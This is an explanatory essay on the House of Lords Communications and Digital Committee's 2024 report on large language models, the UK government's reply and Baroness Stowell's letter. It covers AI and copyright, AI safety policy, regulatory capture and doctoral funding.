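# The House of Lords committee's 2024 criticism of the UK government over AI and copyright

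## The report, the government's reply and the committee's letter

In February 2024 the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee published *Large language models and generative AI*, a report on the systems behind products such as ChatGPT. A large language model (LLM) is an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict and so produce language. The committee thought the UK government was paying too much attention to the technology's remote dangers and too little to its commercial promise, its nearer risks and the people whose writing and pictures had been used to train it. The government replied in April. On 2 May the committee's chair, Baroness Stowell of Beeston, called the government's record on copyright "inadequate and deteriorating" in a letter to the technology secretary, *Response from the Chair to Rt Hon Michelle Donelan MP*.

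Stowell, a Conservative peer and former leader of the House of Lords, was criticising her own party's government. Rishi Sunak's government had spent the previous year presenting the UK as a world leader in AI, hosting an international safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023 and setting up the AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models. Stowell told it that its reluctance to act on copyright amounted to "a de facto endorsement of tech firms' practices". In a press notice, *Lords Communications Committee publishes government response to Large Language Model report*, the House of Lords quoted only the copyright complaints, which fill less than half of the letter. The Scottish magazine Holyrood did much the same in its article that day, *Westminster's work on AI copyright 'inadequate and deteriorating', Lords committee finds* (Villegas, 2024).

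### The committee and its inquiry

Each House of Parliament appoints select committees, which are small cross-party groups of members that investigate particular subjects. The Commons has one for each government department. UK Parliament's *Select Committees* explains that Lords committees instead cover broad themes and draw on members' professional experience. The Communications and Digital Committee had thirteen members in early 2024. Its remit covered the media, digital and creative industries, which partly explains why its report on AI gave a whole chapter to copyright.

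Such a committee can call witnesses, hire specialist advisers and publish its findings, but it cannot make the government act. The Institute for Government's *Select committees*, an independent guide, adds that these committees cannot even compel ministers to attend, and that they rely mostly on goodwill and on political and reputational pressure. Governments have undertaken to respond to committee reports in writing within two months "if possible", according to the House of Lords' rulebook, the *Companion to the Standing Orders*. In January 2015 Stowell, then the minister responsible for the government's business in the Lords, assured peers that departments aimed to meet this deadline (Parallel Parliament, *Select Committee Reports*, 2015). Departments often miss it. In March 2026 her successor as leader of the House counted 29 Lords reports since September 2024 that had not been answered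 within the recommended time (Parallel Parliament, *House of Lords*, 2026).

The committee opened its inquiry on 7 July 2023 to examine how LLMs were likely to develop over the next three years and what the UK should do in that time. It heard 41 expert witnesses, read more than 900 pages of written evidence, held roundtables with small and medium-sized businesses, and visited Google and UCL Business, which commercialises University College London's research. Michael Wooldridge, professor of computer science at Oxford, was its specialist adviser. The committee took evidence from both sides of the copyright dispute, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google DeepMind on one side and the Publishers Association, Getty Images and the Financial Times on the other.

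Its report came out on 2 February 2024. The committee supported the government's general approach and called the Bletchley summit a significant achievement. It then made ten headline recommendations:

1. Prepare quickly for a long period of international competition and technological turbulence.
2. Guard against regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules meant to govern them to their own advantage. Make market competition an explicit aim of AI policy.
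3. Weigh with care the case for open models, which anyone can download, against the case for closed ones, which their developers keep under control.
4. Rebalance strategy away from a narrow view of AI safety and towards opportunity.
5. Invest in computing power, skills and university spinouts, and look into a "sovereign" LLM for the public sector.
6. Support copyright: settle the disputes, by legislation if necessary; let rightsholders (the people and companies that own copyright) check whether developers have used their work; and pay for large licensed datasets.
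7. Act faster on immediate risks, among them cyber attacks, terrorism, child sexual abuse material and disinformation.
8. Review catastrophic risks, meaning more than 1,000 UK deaths and tens of billions in financial damage, and make safety tests mandatory for the riskiest models. Do not let exaggerated fears for human survival distract from this.
9. Give existing regulators the money, staff and powers to deal with AI.
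10. Regulate proportionately, learning from the US, the EU and China without copying them.

### Copyright before the report

The committee knew the history of the sixth recommendation well, having played a part in it. Both sides accepted that copyright gives a rightsholder control over the copying of a work, and that anyone who copies protected material infringes that right unless they hold a licence or can rely on an exception. A licence is the owner's permission, which usually costs money, and an exception is a legal rule that allows a use without permission.

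LLMs raise the question because developers start by copying text. Programs called web crawlers gather it from websites, and the developer's software stores it and splits it into short sequences called tokens, from which the model learns. The finished model contains statistical representations of the training text and may not contain the works themselves, so the legal argument is largely about the copies developers make while building it and whether any exception covers them.

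The most relevant copyright exception covers text and data mining (TDM), which means using computers to copy and analyse large amounts of material to find patterns, including to train AI. UK law allows TDM without a licence only for non-commercial research. The exception covers a university team studying old newspapers but not a company training a chatbot to sell.

In June 2022 the government proposed to remove that limit. After a consultation by the Intellectual Property Office (IPO), the government body responsible for copyright policy, ministers planned to permit mining for any purpose. The law firm Locke Lord thought some would find the plan contentious (*The UK Government Has Published Its Response to Its Consultation*, 2022). According to the UK Government's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence and IP*, anyone with lawful access to a work would have been free to mine it without asking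 the owner again. A publisher could presumably still have charged for a subscription, but it could no longer have stopped subscribers from mining what they could already read, or charged them extra to do so.

The Communications and Digital Committee criticised the plan in an earlier report on the creative industries, arguing that it undercut the industries' business models. Ministers gave way and withdrew the proposal in March 2023, according to Antoniou (2024) in *The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee publishes its report*. In April they told the committee that they would no longer pursue a "broad copyright exception".

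The government turned to negotiation instead. The IPO brought together representatives of technology companies, the creative industries and researchers to write a voluntary code of practice. The code was meant to "make licences for data mining more available" while protecting rightsholders, according to the UK Government's *The government's code of practice on copyright and AI*. The group first met in June 2023. Ministers had originally wanted a code by that summer. In August the legal news service Out-Law reported an autumn date in *UK AI copyright code expected this autumn*, and Viscount Camrose, the minister for AI and intellectual property, later told the committee that he had hoped for the end of the year. Out-Law later learned that the whole group had last met on 12 October. On 6 February 2024, four days after the committee published its report, the government confirmed that the talks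 had failed, as the Australian rights body Copyright Agency reported in *UK working group unable to agree AI copyright code* (2024).

Part of the trouble may have been the choice of participants. *UK's short-lived dream for a code of practice*, written by copyright scholars and published by Wolters Kluwer, criticised the IPO for never openly inviting applications. Getty Images and the AI company Stability AI, which were in litigation with each other, both took part although neither had answered the IPO's earlier consultation. But a better-chosen group would probably have met the same obstacle. OpenAI and Microsoft had told the committee that training on publicly available material did not break copyright law. A company that believes this would give something up and gain little by signing a code that committed it to licences. Dan Conway, chief executive of the Publishers Association, had warned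 the committee that the talks would fail unless the government and the companies first acknowledged that copyright law applied.

The committee's report said that if the IPO process remained unresolved by spring 2024, ministers must set out options and prepare to settle the dispute themselves, with new legislation if necessary. The talks collapsed within a week, meeting that condition, so the government's formal reply was the natural place to set out those options.

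### The reply and the letter

Donelan's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), dated its reply 17 April 2024, about two weeks after the two-month deadline. Parliament published it on 2 May, the same day as Stowell's letter, as *Government response to the Committee's report 'Large language models and generative AI'*. DSIT said it would answer each recommendation, but it answered them in groups, with a single passage on all eight copyright findings.

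The two sides agreed on a good deal. Ministers accepted the committee's comparison of LLMs with the invention of the internet, its view that open models help competition, and its advice against an early law aimed solely at LLMs. They also accepted that developers of the most powerful systems would eventually face binding rules. They rejected a sovereign LLM for the time being because they considered the market too immature. On copyright, they restated the basic rule but said its application to AI was disputed. They reported that the working group had not reached a consensus and declined to comment on cases before the courts. They offered further talks and work on transparency, but no options for legislation.

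Stowell opened her letter with thanks, writing that the committee was pleased with the government's progress and saw "far-sighted thinking" in several areas. She gave copyright more space than any other subject. She contrasted the money and prime-ministerial attention given to AI safety with the IPO's failed roundtables, and complained that ministers would not say whether they supported applying the principle of copyright to LLMs or whether they would change the law to remove any doubt. A week later she made the same point in the Lords chamber, in a speech that Parallel Parliament's *AI* (2024) reproduces.

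The rest of the letter is milder. Stowell repeated the committee's view that the government had shifted too far towards high-stakes safety between April 2023 and January 2024, but she welcomed its support for start-ups, spending on computing power and development of safety tests for high-risk models. She again asked the government to make competition an explicit policy objective. She was "disappointed" that ministers had not publicly committed to stronger safeguards against regulatory capture, and told them that asking staff to declare their interests was not enough.

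Near the end she remarked that the reply showed "more common ground" than the government's first comment to the media had suggested. On the day the report appeared, a DSIT spokesperson had responded, "We do not accept this", according to LBC's *UK should be more positive about AI to avoid missing out* (2024). The spokesperson then defended the government's record on AI research, investment and safety, so "this" most likely meant the charge that the UK was neglecting AI's benefits. The statement did not mention copyright.

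Stowell also wrote that the committee had noticed "substantial similarities" between the reply and the government's response to the consultation on its AI White Paper, the March 2023 policy document that set out its approach to regulation. DSIT had published that consultation response on 6 February, the day it confirmed the end of the IPO talks. The copyright passages of both documents use the same words to describe rightsholders seeking assurance about "their ability to retain autonomy and control over their valuable work". The committee had therefore waited until April for a position on copyright that was largely public four days after its report. In her answer of 16 May, Donelan (2024) thanked the committee for acknowledging that the White Paper response aligned with much of what it had recommended.

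### University funding and foreign influence

Stowell's remaining complaint was about funding for doctoral students. On its visit to UCL Business, the committee had heard that funding changes at Centres for Doctoral Training, which use public money to support groups of PhD students at universities, had caused a significant drop in funded AI places. David Barber, who directed UCL's Centre for Artificial Intelligence, called the situation "alarming". The committee expected many universities to seek replacement funding overseas and considered China a likely source. It noted that Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee had recently warned of Chinese influence in strategic sectors. It therefore asked the government to review how UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder, allocates money for AI doctorates.

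Ministers conceded part of this in their reply. They wrote that UKRI had just funded twelve new AI centres, but that inflation and higher student stipends meant public money would cover fewer students by this route. They hoped private funding would keep the total number of students steady. A separate *Letter to the Chair from Rt Hon Michelle Donelan MP* (2024), also dated 17 April, contains further figures.

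Stowell found the data helpful but the answer insufficient. The committee had asked whether the way UKRI distributed its money left a gap at a few leading institutions, and whether foreign actors might gain outsize influence over sensitive research by filling it. She pointed out that the deputy prime minister had warned against this kind of dependency in a speech on 18 April and had mentioned a review of academic security. She asked whether that review had considered UKRI's allocations.

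Donelan replied that UKRI awards its money through open competitions in which all applicants have equal opportunities. She denied that this created a funding gap, but acknowledged that excellent proposals were often turned down because there were far more good applications than UKRI could fund. On security, she cited a government team that advises universities on the risks of international collaboration, and said her department was leading a review of existing protections, with a consultation to follow in the summer. She did not say whether the review covered UKRI's allocations, the one thing Stowell had asked her to clarify. Open competitions also do not settle the committee's worry, because a strong centre can still end up short of money when there are fewer places, even if the competition is fair.

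The exchange ended there. Sunak called a general election on 22 May, and Donelan's answer appeared on Parliament's website the next afternoon, according to the document list in UK Parliament's *Large language models*.

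## Should ministers have taken a side on copyright?

The last chapter of the committee's report covers copyright, the subject on which its witnesses disagreed most sharply. Ministers would not say whether rightsholders or developers were right, or whether the government meant to change the law. Whether that was reasonable depends partly on which steps in building a model involve copying.

### Where copying happens

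After a crawler fetches a page, the developer saves it in a dataset with billions of others, and software turns the text into numbered tokens. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a passage. After each round, the software compares the predictions with the real text and slightly adjusts the model's weights, the numerical settings that determine its answers. The developer can later release the weights without the dataset.

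Copying plainly occurs when works are collected and stored, since the Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 treats storing a work electronically as reproducing it. Splitting a text into tokens arguably makes another copy, because the tokens keep the order of the words and software can turn them back into text. It is harder to say whether the model's weights contain a copy. Jonas Andrulis, chief executive of the German AI company Aleph Alpha, told the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee that it was technically impossible to trace a sentence from a model to even a handful of sources. A model can also make a copy by repeating a protected passage in an answer. Zoubin Ghahramani of Google DeepMind agreed that rightsholders would have a valid complaint in that case, and said his company took measures to prevent it.

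A commercial AI developer without licences cannot use the text and data mining exception for the copies it makes. That leaves the exception for temporary copies, which lets browsers load web pages without infringing copyright. The Creative Rights in AI Coalition says in its rightsholders' campaign document, *Copyright and AI Mythbuster* (2025), that this exception covers transient or incidental copies that enable a lawful use and have no independent economic significance. The coalition says it does not cover developers who keep their datasets after training. A developer that deleted each page straight after use would have a better argument, but it would still have to show that a copy made to build a commercial product had no independent economic significance.

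### The case that training infringes copyright

Dan Conway of the Publishers Association told the committee that developers infringed copyright when they collected, stored and handled books. He cited Books3, a database of 120,000 pirated titles that he said developers had used. He also rejected the temporary-copy defence, though he stated the rule loosely. He said the original work must have no economic value (House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2023), but the exception concerns the value of the copy.

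Hayleigh Bosher, an intellectual property scholar at Brunel University London, represented neither side but agreed that training without a licence infringed copyright. She disliked the comparison between a model and a person reading because, she said, a reader enjoys a story, while a developer reproduces a vast body of other people's work to build a business. Copyright exists to pay creators so that they keep creating, and she thought courts and ministers should apply it with that purpose in mind, whatever the technology.

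Bosher's argument is probably stronger as a reason to keep the law than as an interpretation of it. Under UK law an unlicensed copy generally infringes whatever the copier's motive, and motive matters mainly when someone claims an exception. Her argument does give courts a reason to interpret the exceptions narrowly. But she would not say that all AI developers infringed copyright, because outsiders could not see what most of them had used.

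Richard Mollet of RELX, which publishes scientific and legal research and also sells AI tools, thought UK law was "pretty clear" that a commercial company needed permission to mine protected works. RELX stood to gain from cheap training data, which makes its support for licences somewhat more credible, but its publishing arm, Elsevier, belongs to Conway's association. News publishers stressed the damage to their business, and DMG Media, which owns the Daily Mail, warned that AI tools built on its articles could make independent, commercially funded journalism impossible.

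### The case that developers need no licence

Microsoft made the most direct legal argument. Copyright protects how an author expresses an idea but leaves the idea free for anyone to use. Microsoft argued that a model learns associations between ideas, and that companies therefore should not need a licence to mine works they can lawfully access.

This describes the finished model better than the dataset used to train it. Someone who copies a whole novel to extract its ideas has still copied the novel, so Microsoft needs an exception to copyright. Its witness, Owen Larter, seemed to recognise this. He told the committee on 14 November 2023 that Microsoft supported a recommendation in Sir Patrick Vallance's review of technology regulation to clarify that UK law contains such an exception (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). In evidence to a later inquiry, Microsoft complained that UK law did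 not make clear that businesses could analyse data in this way.

Ben Brooks, Stability AI's head of public policy, told the committee on 12 September 2023 that models did not store the data they were trained on, and that fair use protected their training in countries such as the United States (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2023). Fair use is a flexible American defence that courts apply case by case. The UK has no exception this broad, so Brooks's answer does little to defend a company that trains its models in Britain.

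OpenAI (2024) told the committee that copyright law "does not forbid training", without naming the exception it had in mind. It put more effort into arguing that it would be "impossible" to train leading models without protected material, because copyright covers nearly everything people write, from blog posts to government documents. That may well have been true, but it shows only that developers needed the material, not that they needed it for free. OpenAI listed licensed data among its three main sources and mentioned a deal with the Associated Press.

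Larter and Rob Sherman of Meta made a better economic case. A model needs so much text that any single work adds very little, and Sherman did not want developers to have to negotiate with each owner or pay for content of no economic value to them. Larter added that if data became very hard to obtain, only the largest companies could train models. The committee was also worried about competition, so it had reason to take Larter's point seriously.

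Collective licensing, in which one body sells permission on behalf of many owners, is one way to license works that are each worth little. The Copyright Licensing Agency said practical schemes already existed. The IP Federation, which represents companies with large intellectual property holdings, thought licensing "not feasible for large scale AI". Even Conway admitted that the voluntary collective licence he wanted was not yet on the market.

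Developers preferred to let rightsholders opt out. Stability AI had received about 165 million requests to leave images out of its training data and promised to honour them in future models. Rightsholders replied that models could not easily unlearn what they had already been trained on. DMG Media said publishers could not always tell whether a crawler was collecting pages for AI training or for a search engine, which brings them readers, so blocking it might reduce their traffic. Bosher argued that an opt-out makes sense only as a condition of an exception to copyright, because the copier must otherwise ask first. The UK had no exception for commercial text and data mining, so developers who offered opt-outs were assuming they could copy works without permission, which was the point in dispute.

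The committee sided with rightsholders on principle. It did not think it fair for technology companies to profit from other people's work without permission or payment. But it said the application of the law was complex, and it did not declare training unlawful.

### What the committee asked for

The committee asked for measures ranging from new legislation to practical help with licensing. Donelan (2024) sent the government's answers with the reply of 17 April, and Stowell (2024) responded to most of them in her letter.

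| Request, with paragraph of the report | The government's reply | Stowell's letter |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a view on whether copyright law protects rightsholders well enough, with options for new law if it is unclear (247) | Restated the basic rule but called its application to AI disputed. Declined to comment on court cases. Gave no view and no options. | Called the argument about court cases "misguided and unconvincing". Asked whether ministers supported the principle and would change the law. |
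| Prepare to settle the dispute, by legislation if necessary, if talks remain unresolved by spring 2024 (249) | Reported that the talks had failed. Promised more engagement by ministers and officials, with no timetable. | Welcomed ministers' involvement but found the next steps unclear. Said the law needed updating. |
| Have developers disclose whether their crawlers collect data for AI training (252) | Said officials were discussing this with interested parties. | Did not mention crawlers. |
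| Help build large licensed datasets, and use government purchasing to reward good practice (256) | Pointed to private deals and collective licensing. Said work on access to data was under way. Did not address purchasing. | Asked for action on licensed data. Did not mention purchasing. |
| Give rightsholders a way to check training data (259) | Agreed that developers should be more open. Promised to find out what was feasible and proportionate. | Welcomed the progress and asked for action quickly. |

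DSIT used the word "procurement" only once in its reply, about expanding the country's research supercomputers. Stowell did not challenge the omission, which is a pity, because government purchasing was one of the few ways ministers could have acted without new legislation. The Copyright Clearance Center, a licensing company, had suggested that the public sector restrict its use of products built on infringement. Officials would have struggled to apply that test while the law was in dispute and training data was secret. But they could have asked bidders to disclose where their data came from, which would have required no opinion on the law.

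The government moved furthest on transparency, which rightsholders needed before they could do much else. Authors who cannot find out whether a developer used their books cannot sue or negotiate with any confidence. Conway wanted authors at least to be able to ask a developer and get an answer, and suggested a searchable record of the works used. Google DeepMind called such schemes technically "challenging". PRS for Music, which collects royalties for songwriters, answered that developers had designed these systems and should have built in record-keeping from the start.

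### Could ministers speak while cases were in court?

The government had already made the argument about live cases before April. Viscount Camrose, the AI minister, told the committee in November 2023 that the government was waiting for the courts. When the report came out, DSIT declined to explain its understanding of the law for the same reason, according to Law360's *Ban Copyright Exploitation In AI Models, Lords Urge UK Gov't*.

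Stowell accepted that ministers should not interpret the law or comment on cases. But she saw no suggestion that announcing a plan to remove legal uncertainty would breach the sub judice conventions, which restrict discussion of active court cases in Parliament.

She was right, because a court deciding whether a developer infringed copyright applies the law in force when the copying took place. A minister can announce a future change to the law without telling the judge how to interpret the existing law. The sub judice rule also expressly preserves Parliament's right to legislate. The committee had made the same distinction in its hearings. Lord Foster of Bath, for example, reminded Meta and Microsoft that they could not discuss outstanding cases, then asked them how they complied with UK copyright law.

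The committee's original request, for the government's view on whether existing law gave rightsholders enough protection, was harder to grant. A minister could hardly answer without saying whether training needed a licence, which was close to what the litigants were arguing about. Judges would not have had to follow the minister's opinion, but one side's lawyers would probably have quoted it. Even promising a new law carries some risk, because if ministers announce that they will make licences compulsory, a developer can argue that they are not compulsory yet. By conceding that interpreting the law was not the government's job, Stowell dropped the most awkward part of the request and kept the part that ministers could meet.

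Ministers could have answered the committee's criticism by publishing options without choosing between them. The next government came close to this with its consultation in December 2024. *Copyright and AI* (2024) stated that copying works to train AI requires a licence unless an exception applies. It also said that the existing framework served neither the creative industries nor the AI sector, and it proposed changes while Getty Images was still suing Stability AI.

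The committee also doubted that the courts would resolve the matter in time. Sherman expected them to take a decade or more. Judges might decide cases on narrow grounds, or the parties might settle. Bosher pointed out that a ruling on one company's conduct would not necessarily clarify the law for everyone else.

### The case for caution

A better reason for ministers to hesitate was that they did not know what law to propose. On 16 May Donelan wrote that the UK was a leader in AI research and home to hugely successful creative industries, and that she wanted both to grow. A week earlier, Camrose had told the Lords that no country had found a "truly satisfactory solution", and that AI work would move abroad to avoid whatever rules a country made.

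A strict rule might have cost Britain AI jobs without earning British authors much, because UK copyright law does not easily reach copying in California. But many developers had little UK model training to move abroad. Onward's *Permission to learn*, a think tank paper that favours looser rules, notes that none of the most prominent language models are trained in the UK, and that London-based Stability AI does all its training abroad. Onward blames legal uncertainty, which the government prolonged by staying silent. Sherman likewise told the committee that certainty about copyright would be valuable to companies that wanted to build models in Britain. Developers and rightsholders therefore both had reason to want the government to take a position, although they disagreed about what it should be.

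Camrose's test of a "truly satisfactory" solution was also very demanding. Other governments had chosen a rule without waiting for one that satisfied everybody. The EU already allowed commercial mining unless the owner objected. Mollet, whose company worked under that system, said it operated "tolerably well", though it was early days. Larter listed Japan, Israel and South Korea among the countries with some kind of exception.

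Stowell's charge of "de facto endorsement" is partly fair. While ministers waited, developers kept their datasets and sold their products. Authors had to work out whether a company had used their books and then pay for a lawsuit, so delay hurt them more. Stowell also suspected that a few large publishers would win licensing deals while smaller ones got nothing. But "endorsement" goes too far. The government had already abandoned its plan to legalise commercial mining, so developers who trained models in the UK lacked the legal protection they wanted and could still lose in court.

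### The reaction in May

Conway called the reply "deeply disappointing" on the day Parliament published it. The Bookseller (2024) reported that he welcomed its support for licensing and transparency but found no tangible commitments, and he asked for a timeline. Mollet, who was on the same side, saw less need for haste. He had told the committee in November that the government was right not to rush into regulation and could set out principles first and put them into law later.

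On 9 May Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, asked in the Lords what ministers were doing now that the plan for a voluntary code had failed. Camrose said the government was "far from content" with the situation, according to Hansard, the official record of debates. Stowell asked what practical support the government was giving collective licensing, so that smaller rightsholders would not be left behind. Camrose welcomed private deals but named no such support.

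Foster then reminded Camrose that he had told the committee successful AI did not depend on infringing copyright. Camrose replied that the industry would not need "long-standing copyright infringement" in "the long term". He had not made either qualification in November, and with them his claim no longer ruled out a good deal of infringement in the short term. Despite the court cases, he also predicted that the eventual solution would include "some modifications to our copyright legislation", along with new technology and international standards.

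In her letter of 16 May, Donelan similarly conceded that a solution might require "legal clarification of the copyright framework", as well as technical tools to give developers access and creators control. In its reply, the government had said only that copyright law should provide certainty and remain fit for the future. Donelan still gave no options or date. Publishers deciding whether to sue and start-ups deciding where to train their models now knew that the law might change, but not whom a change would favour.

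## Was the government too focused on catastrophic AI risk?

The committee complained about the government's AI safety work in its February report. Stowell's letter of 2 May 2024 only restated that complaint, in the past tense, though it is easy to misread as an attack on the work. She praised the business and research schemes that ministers had listed in their defence, but noted that many of them predated the shift towards safety. Those older schemes were weak evidence that the government had since corrected its focus.

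### From taskforce to safety institute

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee based its case on government announcements in 2023. In March the government published its "pro-innovation" White Paper and announced a taskforce to build British capability in foundation models, the large general-purpose systems that include LLMs. In April it gave the Foundation Model Taskforce £100 million and asked it to secure "sovereign capabilities" and encourage organisations to adopt safe models. The emphasis changed in June, when Sunak announced a summit on AI safety and the technology investor Ian Hogarth took charge of the taskforce. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. DSIT took back the original jobs of strengthening British capability and expanding the use of AI in public services.

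Meanwhile, the government closed two bodies that gave it broader advice. On 7 July, the day the committee opened its inquiry, DSIT announced that it was closing the AI Council, which had advised on growth and adoption since 2019. In September the government also disbanded the advisory board of the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The taskforce's new advisers came from AI research and national security.

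Dame Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton, thought AI safety was important but told the committee that the government had "pivoted" into "the tunnel of safety and security risks". She thought earlier priorities were getting less attention, notably skills, adoption by industry and support for disrupted sectors. The committee thought Britain could not stay a leader in safety without a strong AI industry. Moez Draief of Mozilla.ai had told it that people often learned the skills needed for safety work by building commercial models.

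Dame Angela McLean, the government's chief scientific adviser, replied that the rhetoric had changed but the work remained balanced. The committee found some evidence for this, including university research funding and a programme called BridgeAI that helps businesses adopt AI. Hogarth argued that the national security problems were urgent and that the government had to address them before it could really think about opportunities. Camrose admitted that the government's "tone" had veered between innovation and risk. He said ministers had closed the advisory bodies to become more agile, and denied that they had lost interest in responsible innovation.

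The institute's budget supports the committee's criticism less than the announcements do. Camrose put the budget at about £400 million to the end of the decade, with £100 million allocated for the first two financial years. In the reply of April 2024, Donelan compared that £100 million with more than £3.5 billion of public investment in AI since 2014. The comparison favours the government because it covers two years of spending on the institute but ten years of investment in AI. But in 2023 alone, ministers had committed £1.5 billion to computing infrastructure, nearly four times what they planned to spend on the institute by 2030. The committee had a stronger case about ministers' attention and choice of advisers, and Camrose had partly conceded the point about attention.

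### The committee's own view of catastrophe

The committee did not dismiss catastrophic risk. It took its scale from the government's National Risk Register and treated existential risk separately.

| Kind of risk | Size | Within three years | Within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate security risks | Up to 200 deaths, or hundreds of millions of pounds in damage | Expected | No separate forecast |
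| Catastrophic | More than 1,000 deaths, 2,000 casualties or £10 billion in damage | Not likely, but possible | No forecast |
| Existential | A global threat to human life | Almost certainly not | Highly likely not |

It described three ways a catastrophe might happen:

- A model might help someone release a biological or chemical agent. Existing models could already identify pathogens capable of causing a pandemic, but an attacker would still need expertise, materials and probably sophisticated facilities.
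- More advanced models might carry out destructive cyber attacks with little human direction. The committee cited research suggesting that no model could yet do this.
- A model connected to a power or water network might fail suddenly, and engineers might struggle to find the fault because nobody fully understands how such models reach their answers.

McLean told the committee that scientists understood the warning signs of a pandemic but had no equivalent for an AI catastrophe. The committee called this an "intelligence blind spot" and asked the AI Safety Institute to publish, as an immediate priority, an assessment of the engineering routes to catastrophe and its warning signs. It also wanted mandatory tests for the riskiest models, backed by powers to suspend a release or order a recall. It did not trust voluntary promises to last, because the recent turmoil at OpenAI had shown that a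 company's leaders could change suddenly. Britain also had no testing agreements with Chinese developers.

Ministers were willing to do less about catastrophic risk than the committee wanted, even though the committee had accused them of dwelling on it. DSIT described a risk register that covered both immediate and catastrophic risks, but it did not promise to publish the register and did not take up the request for warning indicators. It also declined to "rush to regulate" before it understood the risks.

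The committee's treatment of existential risk is weaker. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the committee that language models were only "a piece of the puzzle" of superintelligence, but he could not say with any certainty that researchers would need more than 20 years to solve the rest. Phil Blunsom of the AI company Cohere saw no strong existential risk from language models. Some industry surveys gave a 10 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2035. These views are compatible with the committee's ten-year forecast, since human-level AI need not threaten human life. But the committee also called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" in its summary, while accepting that experts disagreed about the long-term likelihood. Its ten-year forecast does not address concerns about the next thirty years.

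### Regulatory capture and competition

The committee was suspicious of warnings about existential risk partly because it worried about regulatory capture. It feared that officials without technical knowledge would rely on a small group of company experts, and that the resulting rules would keep new competitors out. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz warned it of a "government-protected cartel" built on speculative claims about risk. Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge, saw "a very serious danger" of capture. Ben Brooks of Stability AI feared that AI would follow earlier technology markets, which had ended up with "one search engine, two social media platforms and three cloud computing providers".

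Some of these witnesses had interests of their own. Stability AI, for example, released open models, which strict safety rules might have restricted. The committee recognised that organisations could gain by playing risks down as well as up. It tried to reconcile its two demands by asking for tests that would not impose undue barriers on smaller companies or open models.

The committee also examined Hogarth's position, because he and his investment platform had put money into companies that his work for the government might affect. DSIT said he had agreed to sell his personal holdings in companies building foundation models or tools to make those models safe. The committee found no suggestion that his investments had influenced policy, but complained that the department had set no public deadline for completing these measures. It wanted a public statement within six months of any such appointment.

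The committee wanted more than the declarations of interest that DSIT offered in April. It had suggested that officials measure how new policies affected competition, invite outsiders to challenge their proposals and consult publicly on technical standards. Donelan did not commit to any of these checks. In her letter of 16 May, she replied that the government had brought experts in-house "without compromising our impartiality", and that the institute was not a regulator and would not determine regulation. In-house experts make a department less dependent on company lobbyists, but Donelan said that these experts had experience from leading AI companies, so they could have brought those companies' assumptions with them.

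She said the government had already made competition a core objective of its plan for digital regulation, and that a bill before Parliament would give the competition authority new powers over AI and other digital markets. This partly met the committee's request, but the committee had wanted competition to be an explicit aim of AI policy itself, so that officials would consider it when they wrote safety standards. A competition authority usually acts after a company has become dominant, when it may be too late to undo the effect of a badly designed standard.

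### The debate of November 2024

The Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, after Labour had won the general election. Hansard's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)* (2024) records the sharpest criticism, which came from Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat. He pointed out that the committee had given existential risk seven of the report's 259 paragraphs and had ended them by hoping that concern would decline. He compared precautions to fire insurance, which people buy even though their house will probably never burn down, and said that extinction allows no second chance.

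His count is correct but a little unfair. The committee devoted another thirty paragraphs to catastrophic risk, the uncontrolled spread of powerful models and mandatory tests, and many of the measures it proposed there would also help against a loss of human control. The insurance argument is harder to answer. It means that a low probability is not enough to justify setting the risk aside, though it doesn't settle how much a government should do to reduce the risk.

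Strasburger had some support within the committee. Lord Griffiths of Burry Port, a Labour member, recalled that its specialist adviser, Michael Wooldridge, had urged members at the start to focus on the positive. Griffiths had disagreed then and was still worried.

Stowell replied that the committee had taken risk seriously but had also found "quite a significant power struggle" in the technology industry. She said members had needed to know where each warning came from so that they did not help to concentrate power in a few companies. A company can exaggerate a danger to burden its rivals, which is a good reason to examine the rules it proposes, but its motives are a poor guide to whether the danger exists. Strasburger had cited Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google so that he could speak freely about existential risk, and commercial interest does not easily explain his warnings.

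Lord Vallance, the science minister, did not take a side on existential risk. He promised binding requirements for the handful of companies developing the most advanced models, and a legal basis for the AI Safety Institute. But on mandatory safety tests, he called the voluntary model "the correct one". It was unclear how the promised bill would differ from existing arrangements, under which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic already gave the institute access to their models.

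### Policy after the debate

Early in 2025 the government showed much of the optimism about AI that the committee had asked for. It launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which aimed to create one of the world's biggest clusters of AI innovation. Weeks later, on 14 February, it renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, a change that DSIT (2025) described as a "reset". Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

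The new remit met only part of the committee's request. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, which fitted the committee's call for faster action on immediate dangers. But the committee had also wanted the institute to have ethicists and social scientists, and methods for detecting discrimination and other social harms. The trade publication eWeek interpreted the change as putting national security ahead of such harms (*UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*). AI Now, a research institute critical of the industry, saw the change as a turn towards defence. The government did not drop the more remote dangers either. In a statement reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2025), it said that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them.

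The promised law did not follow. In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee reported in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that the UK still had no legislative framework for the safety of the most advanced AI. The report identifies ten gaps, including the lack of any legal power to obtain access to models, require reports of incidents or halt a deployment. The first gap is the lack of agreed definitions of acceptable harm and thresholds for risk. The Lords committee had complained of much the same lack almost three years earlier.

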